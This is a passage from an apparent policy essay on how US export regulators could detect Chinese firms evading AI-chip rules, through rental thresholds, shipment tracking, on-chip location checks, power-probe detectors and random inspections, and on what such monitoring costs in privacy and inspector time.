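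If customers are avoiding the rule, rentals should bunch just below the threshold. At most four GB200 racks fit under it, so BIS could compare the number of four-rack rentals before and after the rule. If 10 customers rented four racks and 30 rented five to ten before the rule, and a year later the figures were 35 and 5, about 25 customers had probably cut their rentals to fit. Some might have rented the rest from another operator. BIS won't receive these figures automatically, because a rental below the threshold doesn't need a licence. As a condition of an operator's other licences, it could require the operator to report every rental of a full rack or more by a Chinese-owned customer.

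A new company deserves questions if it has few staff, no obvious customers and the same address as a company that has just lost its supply of chips. Being new isn't suspicious in itself, since data-centre businesses start up all the time. An existing customer also deserves questions if it suddenly replaces a parent company in Shanghai with one in Singapore. It may have really moved, as Manus did for a time, or it may have changed only its paperwork.

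Hardware signals can help distinguish training from other work, but they won't do much to test claims to the recommender exemption, because companies train recommender systems too. BIS would learn more by choosing some claims at random, asking the customer for job logs, and comparing the computing the customer used with the number of people who use its app. It should check large claims more often, but every claim should have some chance of inspection.

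Server makers may be the first to know if chips are going to unlisted countries instead. Nanos and colleagues report that Dell and Super Micro told customers in Southeast Asia that they couldn't ship servers already on order. Those servers will need other buyers, and the makers would see a new delivery address on an old order months before the shipment appeared in official trade figures. BIS should also watch resales by data-centre operators that had Chinese tenants. Shipments to Japan or India could rise without any diversion, because both countries are building data centres for their own use. A rise limited to expensive servers, followed by exports of similar servers to China, would be much stronger evidence of diversion.

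If Chinese laboratories train at home and run their models abroad, as SemiAnalysis thinks they may, BIS will see less training at foreign data centres and could wrongly conclude that training has fallen overall. Detectors at those sites could show whether rented chips had switched from training to inference. Evidence from inside China is harder to get. A growing price premium for smuggled chips would be a sign that laboratories wanted more computing power at home, but the premium might not change if they used Huawei's chips instead or if Beijing let in the H200s it had been refusing. BIS would need to combine prices with satellite estimates of new Chinese data centres and with what laboratories publish about the chips they use.

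BIS should also watch data centres in the United States, which the November rule leaves open to Chinese companies. It may not learn of such use unless it asks the operators or the electricity companies.

### What monitoring costs

Some monitoring methods reveal much more than others. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the time it took to reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the check protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is plausible for the location check alone, but a regulator that also collected readings from every chip would learn when each company was training and how heavily it was using its chips.

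A power probe could expose even more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its parameters and, in some cases, users' text. A regulator could limit the danger by having the probe classify the work on site and send out only the result. The probe could also record less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector was almost as accurate when they kept only one of every 256 measurements.

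Rental reports are commercially sensitive because they can reveal which laboratory is about to train a large model. Operators could replace customers' names with code numbers, as Seferis and Fist suggest, and a central body could add up the totals. That body would become an attractive target for spies, so it should delete records once they are no longer useful.

Inspectors also have to investigate the alarms. If two inspectors spent a week on each of the 109 alarms from the single detector, one round of testing would create almost five years of work for one person. In 2025 CNAS researchers wrote that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An agency with so few staff should first pay for a second signal or more inspectors, because a more sensitive detector would mainly produce alarms that the agency couldn't investigate.

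Every review level also gives people another number to work around. If BIS asked for reports on rentals of a full rack, some customers would rent less than a rack. If it questioned companies less than a year old, some buyers would use an older company. BIS has to publish the legal limit so that companies can obey it, but it could keep its review levels confidential and change them periodically. This is fair as long as crossing a review level leads only to questions, not a penalty.

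Companies cannot avoid random checks by staying below a threshold. An agency that can carry out 200 inspections a year might use 40 of them on sites chosen at random from those that nothing has flagged. If inspectors find violations at these sites about as often as at flagged ones, the agency's warning signs are not working and it should replace them.
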